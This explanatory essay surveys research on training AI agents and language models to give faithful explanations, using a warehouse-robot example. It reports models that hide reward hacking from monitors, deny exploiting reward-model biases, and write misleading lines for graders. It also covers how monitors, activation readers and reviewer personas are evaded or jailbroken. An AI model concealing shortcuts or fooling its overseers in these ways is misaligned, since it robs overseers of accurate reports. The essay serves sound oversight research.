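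A reward for arriving early would create the missing conflict between earning reward and explaining honestly if it encouraged the car to roll through stop signs and the grader penalized any explanation that mentioned this. NVIDIA's agreement check would flag a car that wrote "stop at the sign" and kept moving, but it would pass one that wrote "continue straight through the junction, which is clear" and did so, even though that explanation omits the stop sign.

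## Can explanations be rewarded for being accurate?

The driving graders compared an explanation with an expert's account, the planned path or a critic's judgment of consistency, and a planner could satisfy all of them without giving its real reason. Another kind of grader changes something in the scene, lets the agent act again, and checks whether the explanation predicted the result. This tests the explanation's *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how well it lets a reader predict what the agent would do in a different situation. An agreeable explanation gets no extra reward from this grader unless its predictions are right.

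### Checking a claim by changing the scene

Suppose the warehouse robot slows from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second and reports, "I slowed because there was a person in the aisle". The engineers have the run saved in a simulator, so they restart it from just before the robot slowed, with the person removed and everything else unchanged. If the robot still slows, the report was wrong.

That test can catch an invented reason but not an omitted one, so the engineers repeat it for other things in the scene. The numbers here are made up.

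| Change | Speed afterwards | Did the factor have influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the person | 0.5 m/s | No |
| Remove a shadow on the floor | 1.4 m/s | Yes |
| Swap the heavy parcel for a light one | 1.1 m/s | Yes |
| Remove a wet-floor sign | 0.5 m/s | No |
| Charge the battery | 0.5 m/s | No |

The grader gives a report one point for each factor it mentions that had an influence, and one point for each factor it omits that had none. A report loses one point for leaving out the shadow and another for inventing the person.

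| The robot blames | Points out of 5 | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 2 | 0.33 |
| Nothing in particular | 3 | 0.50 |
| All five factors | 2 | 0.50 |
| The shadow and the heavy parcel | 5 | 1.00 |

If a report gets one point for each factor it correctly mentions or leaves out, a report that mentions no factors scores well, because most things in a scene have no influence. If the engineers tested 100 factors and only two mattered, that report would get 98 points. The balanced score fixes this by averaging the share of influential factors that the report mentions and the share of other factors that it leaves out. A report that mentions nothing then scores 0.5, as does one that lists everything.

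Influence can also be measured by degree. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes objects from photographs and measures how far a model's answer probabilities shift, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete change). When the question was whether a woman was wearing sunglasses, erasing them shifted the probabilities by 0.996. The engineers could likewise compare the policy's action probabilities at the moment of slowing, without finishing each run.

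Removing one factor at a time misses reasons that are each sufficient on their own. If the robot would slow for either the person or the sign, it still slows when only one is removed, so neither seems to matter. Removing both reveals their influence, but with ten factors there are 1,024 combinations to test.

An accuracy reward is also the same whether the reported reason is good or bad. To check a report about a delivery, the engineers could move the light sensor a metre away from the bay. If the gripper follows the sensor, the sensor influenced the action and an accurate report has to mention it. If an accurate report adds λ to the reward, an admitted shortcut earns 0.9 + λ and proper work earns 0.6 + λ. The robot therefore keeps taking the shortcut but reports it, and the supervisor can fix the sensor.

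The supervisor might also deduct 0.5 for each admission, which lowers the reward for an admitted shortcut to 0.4 + λ. Suppose the engineers move the sensor in only a share d of their checks, and a bland report gets full marks in the rest. A concealed shortcut then earns 0.9 + (1 − d)λ, and proper work earns more only if dλ is above 0.3. The same threshold applies to a penalty for shortcuts that a camera catches.

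### Teaching language models to name what influenced them

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained two eight-billion-parameter language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, with a reward for agreement between what their explanations mentioned and what influenced their answers. They asked each model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with some text inserted. The insertion was sometimes a random word, such as "secretly" in a sentence about Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report, and sometimes an opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

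Influence, I, is 1 if the insertion changed the model's answer and 0 if it didn't. Mention, M, is 1 if the explanation of the new answer contains the inserted word or refers to the person whose opinion was inserted, and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 when M = I and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions in the data changed the answer, so always or never mentioning them would earn 0.5 on average.

The researchers had three hypotheses:

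- a model can learn to detect which insertions change its own answers;
- reinforcement learning can teach it to mention those insertions and leave out the rest;
- both skills carry over to new datasets and to the other kind of insertion.

To test detection, they trained the models on examples to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had made a difference. The correlation between Qwen's answers and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words, and from −0.05 to 0.59 for opinions. (The paper's text and tables give conflicting results for Llama.) But when asked to explain their answers, these models rarely mentioned the influences they had learned to detect, and often claimed that the word had made no difference.

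Reinforcement learning changed the explanations. The table gives the correlation between influence and mention, first on questions like those in training and then on two datasets the models had not trained on.

| Model and insertion | Familiar datasets, before and after | New datasets, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
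| Llama, opinion | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen, opinion | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

If omissions and inventions are equally common, a correlation of 0.66 means that about 83% of explanations are right, and 0.40 means about 70%. On new datasets, only Qwen's explanations of opinions stayed largely accurate.

Almost nothing carried over between random words and opinions. The exception was a correlation of 0.178 for Llama, which Cheah and colleagues take as a hint that the model had learned a general rule about disclosure. They write that this model was trained on random words and tested on opinions, but their table gives 0.178 for the reverse direction and only 0.057 for the one they describe. I would not rely on their argument, because it depends on the model having been trained on random words, which they say are harder to learn as a fixed phrase.

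The mention test is also easy to pass without explaining anything. In one example, inserting the word "tutorially" into an option made Llama switch to another answer. After training, Llama's explanation used the word in passing and earned the full reward, although a reader would not learn from it that the word had changed the answer. The test can also miss relevant explanations. When the inserted word was "smilingly", Qwen's explanation before training discussed smiling but earned nothing, because the program that looks for mentions missed it. Training also made explanations shorter, especially those that mentioned no influence, which lowers the risk of an accidental mention.

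A language model that reads the explanation can replace the word search. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had a second model read the first model's reasoning and predict its answer to a changed question. Reasoning that led to a correct prediction earned reward. When the questions contained planted cues, such as a professor's supposed opinion, this training raised a monitor's score by 31 to 48 points out of 100 on four datasets. On one of them, the share of cues influencing the answer that the monitor detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's doughnut, one trained model first argued that it was, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". It still deferred to the user because the reward depended only on whether it disclosed doing so.

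Influence labels can also go out of date. Cheah's team computed theirs before training, but a word that changed the original model's answer may not change the trained model's. The team did not measure this drift, and some of the gains may come from the trained model's answers shifting towards the old labels.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that labels describing a model's earlier behaviour can still be useful. They trained Qwen3 to explain its earlier behaviour while penalising changes in that behaviour. When the old and current behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. The researchers also altered the model's activations at many points and found that, with the penalty, alterations that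 shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation too (a correlation of 0.89, against 0.53 without it). This suggests that the explanation had come to draw on the computation behind the answer.

### A reward that needs no changed scenes

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for being informative about the output that follows it. Nobody labels the output or changes the prompt, and no monitor's verdict enters training. The model makes n attempts at the same prompt x, each with reasoning z and an output o. Attempt i earns

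rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where π is the model's probability and |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. The first term measures how likely the output is after its own reasoning. The second measures how likely it is, on average, after the reasoning from all n attempts. The average reward estimates the *conditional mutual information* between reasoning and output, which is how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the output when the reader already knows the prompt.

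Suppose a version of the robot reads its own sentence before it acts, and makes four attempts at a delivery, two properly and two with the shortcut. Each sentence states which method the robot will use, and each action has a probability of 0.9 after a sentence that states it and 0.1 after one that states the other. An action's average probability over the four sentences is 0.5, so each attempt earns a reward of log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If all four sentences are "Deliver to bay 4", each action has the same probability after every sentence, so the reward is zero. The reward therefore favors the informative sentences over the bland one, even though nobody has identified the shortcut.

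However, a robot that always takes the shortcut gets no reward for saying so, because there is no uncertainty to remove. Longer outputs such as computer programs nearly always vary, but they may differ only in their details while all of them cheat, in which case admitting the cheating still gets no reward.

Anwar and colleagues add a cap on the reward, so that the most informative quarter of attempts get no extra reward for being even more informative. They also add a penalty when training changes which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. This discourages private codes, because a private code would give old sentences new meanings.

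They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one after training for brevity, one after pressure from a monitor, and one after training on documents about monitoring. For the model trained for brevity, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability score on science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% on a broader test of knowledge and 24% on competition mathematics. The original loss was modest, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale with a maximum of 4.

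The other two models had learned to conceal misbehaviour.

| What the model concealed | How often it misbehaved, before and after | Share the monitor caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on programming problems | 86% → 27% | 1% → 37% |
| Defects in a product | 56% → 25% | 40% → 93% |

On the programming problems, undetected cheating fell from 85% to about 17% of all attempts, though the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained.

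The models misbehaved less, even though the reward doesn't refer to misbehaviour. The researchers distinguish *revelation*, in which the model discloses what it was already doing, from *replacement*, in which it shifts to different reasoning and different behaviour. To see which had happened on the programming problems, they gave the retrained model's reasoning to the earlier, cheating version. That version then solved 48% of the problems, up from 12% with its own reasoning. So retraining had mostly replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning that led even the old version to write honest code. The reward doesn't guarantee this change, because an informative plan to cheat would be rewarded as much.

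Dropping the penalty on changed meanings reduced cheating further, to 11%. But only 21% of programs then passed all the tests, compared with 49% under the full method, and the monitor's false alarms rose from 4% to 20%.

The researchers also trained undamaged models. On three collections of harmful requests, monitors read part of the model's reasoning and predicted whether it would respond safely. Training raised the monitors' balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%) by 3 to 11 percentage points, and unsafe responses became rarer on two of the three collections.

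There is less evidence that training made the reasoning influence the answer more. In one test, the share of reasoning texts with at least one step that clearly shifted the answer rose from 24% to 32%, which is within the margin of error, and the texts became about twice as long. The paper also claims that the reasoning of undamaged models was rated higher after training, but in one of its tables the ratings on science questions are 3.64 to 3.66 after training, below the original model's 3.79. These ratings may come from separate rounds of rating.

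### Influences that nobody thought to vary

A counterfactual reward covers only the changes that someone tries. If the robot slows whenever a lamp flickers and the simulator has no lamps, the robot loses no reward for leaving the lamp out of its report. The evidence is mixed on whether practice with people, shadows and parcels teaches the robot to disclose other influences as well.

Hase and Potts found no transfer between planted cues and more general changes to a question, such as asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture. Training directly on the general changes improved predictions by only about two points, and on two of four datasets the gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better reasoning. Training also did little for cues that argue against an answer, such as a fake comment marking it as incorrect. The monitor's score rose from 53 to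 57 for these cues, but from 34 to 72 for cues that favour an answer.

Engineers can widen the search by automating it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had a language model look for unexpected behaviour in another model's responses, mostly to real users' prompts. The investigating model then proposed causes and tested them by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", a change few people would have thought to test, the error appeared in only one of 30.

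The researchers then trained two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved on new investigations, on prompts from a different source and on planted hints, so the training transferred more broadly than the narrower methods had. Free-form explanations did less well, helping weak models predict behaviour but misleading stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. This result is more worrying for the warehouse, because the supervisor reads a report instead of asking about individual edits.

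It is also unclear what such a model learns about itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained a second model on the same data about the first, and it predicted the first model's behaviour just as well as the first model did. So the training may teach a model what generally influences models, without teaching it to consult its own internal state. An explainer that relied on such general patterns could be right most of the time and still miss an unusual influence.

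### When the agent can recognise the test

The robot writes its report before anyone changes the scene, so it can't tailor the report to the test. But it could still behave differently in the changed scene. Suppose it slows for shadows but says it slows for people, and editing a person out of the camera images leaves a faint smudge. If the policy speeds up whenever it sees a smudge, the false report looks correct. The accuracy reward could train the policy to do this unless the designers block its gradient from reaching the policy.

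Edited photographs do contain such traces. Manalu and colleagues had five people rate the results of three programs that erase objects from driving footage. The best program averaged 4.61 out of 5 and the others 3.40 and 3.65, largely because it also erased shadows, reflections and glare. The researchers threw out edits that left clues, such as the red glare of an erased vehicle's tail-lights. Leftover glare can spoil the test even for an honest agent, because if the car still slows for the glare, the vehicle will seem not to have affected its decision.

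A simulator avoids this because it deletes the person from its records before it draws the image. It can still produce scenes that never occur, such as a trolley moving with nobody pushing it, and the policy may react to how odd the scene is. A useful second test is to replace the person with a stack of boxes. If the robot slows for the boxes too, it was responding to an obstacle, and the explanation "person" was too specific.

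Some influences on a model's behavior can't be tested cleanly. Karvonen's team gives the example of a model that behaves well because it suspects someone is evaluating it, but doesn't write this down. An experimenter can remove obvious signs of an evaluation from the prompt, but can't remove the suspicion while leaving everything else unchanged.

### What the checks cost

Manalu's team needed 3,246 frame-by-frame outlines to erase 425 objects. Software drew the outlines, but people had to review and correct them. The automated investigations of language models each took 5 to 15 experiments and cost about $1 to $2, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigator. Without the cheaper investigator, checking a million reports would cost $1 million to $2 million.

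For the robot, testing five factors with 30 reruns each would take 150 reruns per report. The engineers could instead test one randomly chosen factor after each report. The expected number of points per factor stays the same, but individual scores become noisier, so training needs more of them. If the policy is frozen, the engineers can avoid many more reruns, because influence then depends only on the policy and the scene. They can measure it once for each saved moment and use the result to score every report the head writes about that moment. The mutual-information reward needs no reruns because it reuses attempts the training method already collects.

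### Fitting the rewards to an explanation head

Cheah's reward suits a read-only head fairly well. Cheah's models had already chosen an answer when they wrote the explanation, and the reward updated them only on the explanation. In a language model, those updates can still change later answers, but blocking the gradient from the head would keep them from changing the robot's policy. The engineers would freeze the policy, measure what influences its actions in the simulator, and reward the head for naming those influences. They would also need a better test than a word search, because "I slowed despite the shadow" and "I slowed because of the shadow" both mention the shadow. As in Hase and Potts's method, a fixed language model could read the explanation and predict whether the robot would slow without the shadow.

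The head may lack the information it needs, because the latent state may represent both the person and the shadow without recording which of them affected the policy. The head would then have to learn from many examples how the policy tends to act. A language model with eight billion parameters only partly succeeded at this, so a small network may not succeed. Giving the head the policy's action probabilities for a few altered latent states might help, since it could compare them before writing.

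If the head and the policy share layers, the reward also changes the policy, so the measured influences gradually become inaccurate. Guo's results suggest keeping the behaviour close to the original, and the engineers could also repeat the measurements periodically. The policy might also come to depend on fewer things, because simple behaviour is easier to explain. That would be welcome if it only stopped reacting to shadows, but it might also stop reacting to people.

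The mutual-information reward must be changed to work with a read-only head. The policy never reads the report, so the report's contents don't affect the probability of any action, and the reward is always zero. The engineers would need a separate reader that predicts the action from the report, and would use its probabilities in place of π. They should train the reader on accurate descriptions in ordinary English and then freeze it, because if the reader and head were trained together, they could develop a private code. In a design like Hu and Clune's, where the policy reads a sentence before each move, the original formula applies almost directly, and the penalty on changed meanings would discourage the policy from reinterpreting its instructions.

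Even then, the reward favours describing the action over explaining it. "I swung the gripper through the beam" could earn the full reward without giving a reason. It would still be much better for the supervisor than "Delivery registered at bay 4".

A simulator helps with both methods because it can restart the robot from the same moment, either to change one factor or to collect several attempts for comparison. A real warehouse never repeats a moment exactly. It also contains things the simulator's designers left out, such as dirt on the camera lens or a worker's reflective jacket, and the head won't have been trained to report their influence.

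## Does keeping the explainer apart from the agent's reward remove the pressure?

Rewarding accuracy requires someone to check the explanations, and in a real warehouse nobody can check most of them. Designers can also try to remove the robot's incentive to report falsely by separating its explanations from the reward that trains its behaviour. They can leave the explanations ungraded, give them a separate reward, prevent training on the explanations from changing the policy, or freeze the agent and train another model to describe it.

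### Leaving explanations ungraded

OpenAI has a policy against directly grading chains of thought when it trains reasoning models, and Anthropic has a similar aim. OpenAI's reason is that a model rewarded for reasoning that looks aligned may leave out incriminating thoughts while it misbehaves. OpenAI restated the policy in 2026 in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, after discovering that it had accidentally broken it. It found no clear damage from the accidents, but still expects monitorability to decline under enough such pressure.

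In the simple model of the warehouse robot, this policy sets λ, the weight of the grade, to zero. Admitting a shortcut then doesn't lower the robot's reward, so training no longer favours bland reports, but it doesn't favour admissions either. If the explanation head learned only from examples of proper deliveries, it will go on describing shortcuts as deliveries. The policy suits language models better because they start out fairly candid, and training on the grade could make them less so.

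The task reward can still change the explanations through spillover. If spillover causes most of the harm, a ban on grading explanations arguably gives up a useful training signal for little benefit. Anwar and colleagues' results on reward hacking only partly support this argument. On their programming task, the monitor lost accuracy only when its own verdict was part of the reward, so a ban on grading would have helped there.

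### A separate reward for confessing

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to write a confession after the main answer. They rewarded honest confessions separately from performance on the task. According to *Split Personality Training*, the confessions missed little of the models' misbehaviour.

The warehouse example shows why the separation could help. Suppose the robot keeps its 0.9 for a shortcut whatever it confesses afterwards. A camera checks one run in ten, without the robot knowing which, and on those runs the confession earns a point if it matches the recording. After a shortcut, the robot can expect 0.1 for admitting it and nothing for denying it, so training favours the admission. This would hold even if the camera checked one run in a thousand, although the robot would learn much more slowly. When an admission reduced the reward by 0.5, by contrast, the expected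 penalty for concealment had to exceed 0.5 before admitting a shortcut earned more than hiding it.

The robot still takes the shortcut, because nothing has reduced the 0.9, but the supervisor learns about it and can repair the sensor. If the supervisor instead deducts 0.5 from the task reward after each confession, the old pressure can come back. Fewer confessions would mean more task reward, and the updates from that reward can change the explainer's words through shared weights.

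A separate reward also doesn't give the grader any more information. If the grader has only the sensor log, the robot can still score full marks by simulating the grader. And if the grader believes every confession, assuming that nobody would confess falsely, the robot can score full marks by always confessing.

One related result suggests that graders may not need to check everything. *Split Personality Training* describes work in which Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, which are easy to check. The models then also admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. If that holds more widely, practice on checkable runs could make a robot more candid about runs that graders can't check. However, both this method and confessions train the weights the model uses for its ordinary work, so honesty training could in theory make the model worse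 at its task.

### An honest reporter in separate weights

*Split Personality Training* avoids that risk by putting the reporter in a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that engineers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers the user. The engineers then switch it on and add an instruction, such as a request to review the answer for misconduct, and the "honest persona" writes a review that ends in a pass or a fail. The engineers remove the review from the conversation before the model continues. Training the persona therefore cannot change the model's answers, so the engineers can make it as suspicious as they like.

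The examples came from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote tasks with two sets of background instructions, one neutral and one likely to cause misbehaviour. For an essay review, the second set might tell the model not to upset the author. The target model answered under one set. Claude, which knew both sets and which one had produced the answer, then wrote a review of that answer for the persona to imitate. This extra knowledge was meant to avoid the human simulator problem. If someone who saw only the answer could have written the reviews, the easiest way for the persona to imitate them would be to predict what such a person would say.

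The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 that other researchers had trained to exploit a set of fictional biases in its reward model and to deny doing so. One of these biases favours answers that give a country's population in brackets, even when the population is irrelevant.

| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The altered model itself | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 | 46.1% | 98.3% |
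| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Honest persona, with no training on reward hacking or related topics | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The paper's main comparison, 96% against nearly 0%, uses two different measures. The 96% is an average of both columns, and the altered model scores 50% on that measure. The claim that outsiders can't see these biases is also too strong, since ordinary Llama flagged almost half of the answers that exploited them without any information about the biases. But the persona caught twice as many with only slightly more false alarms, and its reviews often named the fictional bias, which it was very unlikely to name by chance. The researchers trained each version only once and reported the best result from two to four instructions.

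It is less clear whether the persona reads the states that produced the answer. Once the adapter is on, the model reprocesses the whole conversation with slightly different weights, so its activations differ from the originals. When the researchers made the persona work from the original activations, overall accuracy fell to between 85% and 87%.

The researchers also tried to measure how much the persona infers from the visible text. They swapped the background instructions, so that answers written under neutral instructions appeared beneath the biased ones, and vice versa. A persona for the model Gemma, trained and tested on Gemma's own answers, lost 9.2 percentage points of accuracy. One trained and tested on another model's answers lost 4.5 points. Because this second persona had no earlier reasoning of its own to draw on, the paper attributes the remaining 4.7 points to Gemma's knowledge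 of its own reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that this estimate is rough, but it suggests that the persona relies on surface clues about as much as on private knowledge.

The persona had other weaknesses. It was poor at detecting invented statistics unless it had trained on them, possibly because a model that makes up a number doesn't always represent it as false. In many cases it described the reward hack correctly, then argued that the hack was legitimate and passed the answer. None of the thirty attempts to manipulate only the main model fooled the persona, but an automated attacker that targeted the persona directly succeeded after about four attempts on average. Adding a sentence about jailbreaking to the instruction stopped these attacks on one model but made no difference on another.

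The robot's equivalent is a read-only head with a blocked gradient. It would still learn to give the bland report if a grader penalized admissions. The persona was candid because its training examples were candid. Further training on the task can also change the latent state that the head reads, so its reports may become inaccurate.

### How to train a translator on a frozen agent

Designers who want more separation can finish training the agent, freeze its weights and train another model to translate the agent's internal states. The agent's reward is then never used to train the translator, and training the translator can't change the agent.

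One way to do this, called LatentQA, uses questions with known answers. Pan and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2024:

1. Give the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and record its activations during a conversation.
2. Insert those activations into the translator's input, alongside a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
3. Train the translator to give the answer that the instruction implies.

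*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) expanded this to about a million examples. It added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a statement was true. It also added a task that needs no human labels, in which the translator must reproduce up to 20 tokens from just before or after the recorded activations. The translator is a copy of the target model with an adapter, and training one for an eight-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one high-end processor.

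Karvonen and colleagues then used these translators on models that other teams had trained to keep secrets. When a model gave hints about a word without stating it, the translator named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. On models that followed a hidden instruction, it scored 59% against 52%. Nobody had trained the translators on secretive models, so they had learned more than how to answer familiar questions. But the researchers warn that the translators are often wrong and usually answer even when they have little evidence, because they were not trained to express doubt.

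A simulated warehouse would supply plenty of known answers. Engineers could record the robot's latent state, ask whether the parcel is in the bay, and take the correct answer from the simulator. But the robot would be at a disadvantage because it needs a translator built from a different network, whereas a language model already works with words and can serve as its own translator. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that one model can learn to read another's activations, but that models explain their own computations better than a different model does.

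Natural language autoencoders need no known answers, because a description is rewarded when a second model can rebuild the activation from it. The reward doesn't depend on a reader liking or believing the description, but the two models could still develop a private code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The second model could still rebuild the activations almost as well, so its success did not depend much on the exact wording. Dingeto's later experiments on artificial scenes did find codes, so the result may not hold for every autoencoder.

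These translations have turned up things that a model's output left out. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The translations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and a separate method of tracing causes inside the model supported this. In another case, a model told not to use macros used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The translations described the line as a way to mislead a grader, a purpose the model's own text never mentioned.

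However, the descriptions contained many false claims about the text that the model was reading, and the rate of false claims did not fall during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than details, and put more weight on claims that recur at several points in the text. They could check claims about the text against the text, but no such check exists for a claim that a model meant to mislead someone. They therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

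### What does a translator miss?

A translator usually reads only part of the agent. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) studied a translator trained only on layer 24 of a language model. It named some secret words more reliably when given activations from an earlier layer. A version that read 28 layers at once recovered more of these words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that an earlier layer could reveal more. They studied a model with a hidden aim of exploiting reward biases. A translator trained near the middle layer described that aim, while one trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned only individual biases.

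A translator can't recover information that the agent never kept, however many layers it reads. Das and colleagues' agent learned to keep more of the information needed to answer the questions once corrections from the answering network could reach it. A frozen agent can't learn to do this.

Translators seem weakest at explaining why the agent acted as it did, which is the question that matters most here. Bazzani and Mossing gave a model multiple-choice questions with a wrong answer marked as if it were correct. When the model chose the marked answer, they tested whether the translation revealed if the model would have answered correctly without the mark. Performance improved during the first 100 rounds of training, then stayed flat for the remaining 400, and none of their redesigns helped. They suggest that an activation may carry little information about what the model would have done in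 other circumstances. They also cite a finding that several methods of reading activations did no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour.

If that is right, a translator could report that the robot's gripper is swinging and that the beam is broken, but not that the robot would have followed the sensor if someone had moved it. The engineers would still have to move the sensor to find out.

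Longer training doesn't reliably help. On mathematics problems, the translations named a plausible method less often after the first 100 rounds, even though the activations rebuilt from them kept getting closer to the originals. Bazzani and Mossing think that details useful for rebuilding an activation may crowd out details useful to an auditor. Further training can also create blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes fine-tuned oracles that miss particular concepts, and notes that an unreported concept can still be present in the activation. A supervisor who reads that nothing is wrong therefore can't tell whether the agent's state is harmless or the translator has missed something.

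On the other hand, a separate translator can sometimes report things that the agent can't. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen3-8B had to name the native language of people who had written essays in English. It usually did better reading translations of its own activations than reading the essays, so its activations evidently held information that it could not put into an answer. An explanation head on the robot might have the same problem if it had learned only from stock reports.

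### When a separate explainer learns to please

An explainer kept apart from the agent's reward still faces pressure if its own explanations are graded. Yang and colleagues trained a language model to explain the decisions of agents playing the strategy game StarCraft and of language models answering exam questions. The explainer is given the situation and what happened before it, but not the agent's internal state or decision. It writes its reasoning, which other language models use to estimate how likely each possible decision is. The explainer's reward increases with the probability they assign to the agent's actual decision.

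Since these judges make mistakes, the researchers trained another network to correct their scores. The main proof assumes that each score is the true human judgement plus random noise that averages zero, which the network learns to remove. Rewarding the explainer with the corrected scores worked better than using the uncorrected ones. In StarCraft, GPT-4o, acting as the reader, inferred the agent's decision from 76.4% of the explanations, against 64.0% with uncorrected scores and 58.2% with imitation alone. But the proof doesn't cover a bias that all the judges share. If they all find confident explanations more convincing than they should, the error doesn't average out, and the explainer can learn to sound confident.

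This reward does favour accuracy about what the agent decides. If the warehouse robot usually takes the shortcut, an explanation scores well when it leads the reader to expect a swinging gripper. But an explanation can give the wrong reason and still score well. "The bay looks blocked, so the robot signals with its gripper" could lead to the right prediction as easily as "the sensor gives a point for any interruption". The explainer has no access to the robot's latent state, so it can't tell which is true, and the reward favours whichever one readers find easier to follow. In a test on mathematics questions, 60% of the human participants rated this method's explanations the most logical of the three compared, which is evidence that readers found them convincing but not that they were faithful.

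Grading a translator for truth can also make it vague. Bazzani and Mossing tried penalising false claims throughout training, and the descriptions became less false, apparently because they became vaguer. One source text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary translator wrongly placed the event in Berkeley and Chicago. The graded translator called it an academic event or presentation that was likely to involve a university, which is hard to fault but tells the reader little. Neither translator had an incentive to hide anything, but a vague claim is less likely to be penalised.

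The researchers got better results by adding the grade only for the final 50 rounds and rewarding claims that were both specific and correct. Accuracy rose substantially and vagueness only a little, although the translator became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations. Another option is to prevent vagueness by allowing only fixed answers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a system called StateWitness, which reads a model's internal states and compares how strongly it favours each of two fixed answers to a question about deception. The robot's engineers could similarly ask "Is the parcel in the bay, yes or no?", though they would have to think of the question first.

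An older approach did without a grader. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a set of "influence predictors" alongside an agent, one for each source of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous staircase. The predictor for source c estimates how strongly that source affects an action a in a situation s:

U(s, a) = |r| + γ × max U(s′, a′).

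Here r is the reward from source c alone, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and γ gives later rewards less weight. The predictors learn from the agent's experience but never influence its actions. When a user asks why the agent didn't go up, a program compares the predictors' outputs along the agent's route and the user's, then fills in a template to give an explanation, such as that going up risks a fall down the stairs. In a study with human participants, these explanations helped people guess the agent's actions better than other standard types of explanation did.

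No reader's opinion enters the training, so the predictors can't learn to please anyone. The explanations can still mislead, because people choose the names for the sources of reward. The warehouse's designers would probably label the sensor's point "delivery". If someone asked why the robot didn't set the parcel down, the program would calculate that swinging the gripper earns the point sooner. With γ = 0.95, a point that arrives ten steps earlier counts about 1.7 times as much. The template would then report that swinging the gripper leads to a faster delivery. If the designers had named the source "sensor triggered", the template would have used the same numbers to report that swinging the gripper triggers the sensor sooner, which would have exposed the shortcut.

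The predictors also describe the rewards around the agent, which may differ from what the policy has learned. The maximum in the formula assumes the agent will go on to pursue that one source as well as it can, but the actual agent may not. Alabdulkarim and colleagues claim a high degree of faithfulness compared with explanations modelled on human ones. That comparative claim seems fair, but a separately learned estimate of why an action earns reward doesn't record what caused the agent to take it.

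### If the agent trains on its own translation

Designers will be tempted to use a good translator as a grader. Suppose a frozen translator reads the robot's latent state and reports 95% of shortcuts, and the designers deduct 0.5 for each one it reports. A shortcut now earns 0.9 − 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.43, on average. Proper work earns 0.6, so training discourages the shortcut. But any shortcut the translator misses still earns 0.9. If training changes the latent state so that the translator reports fewer than 60% of shortcuts, they will again earn more on average than proper work.

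This is probably harder for the robot than learning a new stock sentence, because the policy needs the latent state to control the gripper. But a network can represent the same fact in many ways, and a frozen translator has learned only those that occurred in its training. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that models get around such readers when the task still rewards the concept the reader penalises. Longer training can degrade the original reader even when the scoring model stays frozen, so a method that looks safe in a short experiment may fail in a longer one.

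The engineers could retrain the translator regularly with answers from the simulator. They could also keep a second translator out of the reward and check whether its translations start to differ from the first one's. But if they keep changing the training until the second translator no longer flags problems, they are selecting for robots that it can't interpret.

Developers can also act on a translation without rewarding anything. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The translations showed the model treating the user as a foreign speaker long before it replied. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. Developers can remove such examples without teaching the model to produce more agreeable translations.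 In the warehouse example, they would replace the light sensor.

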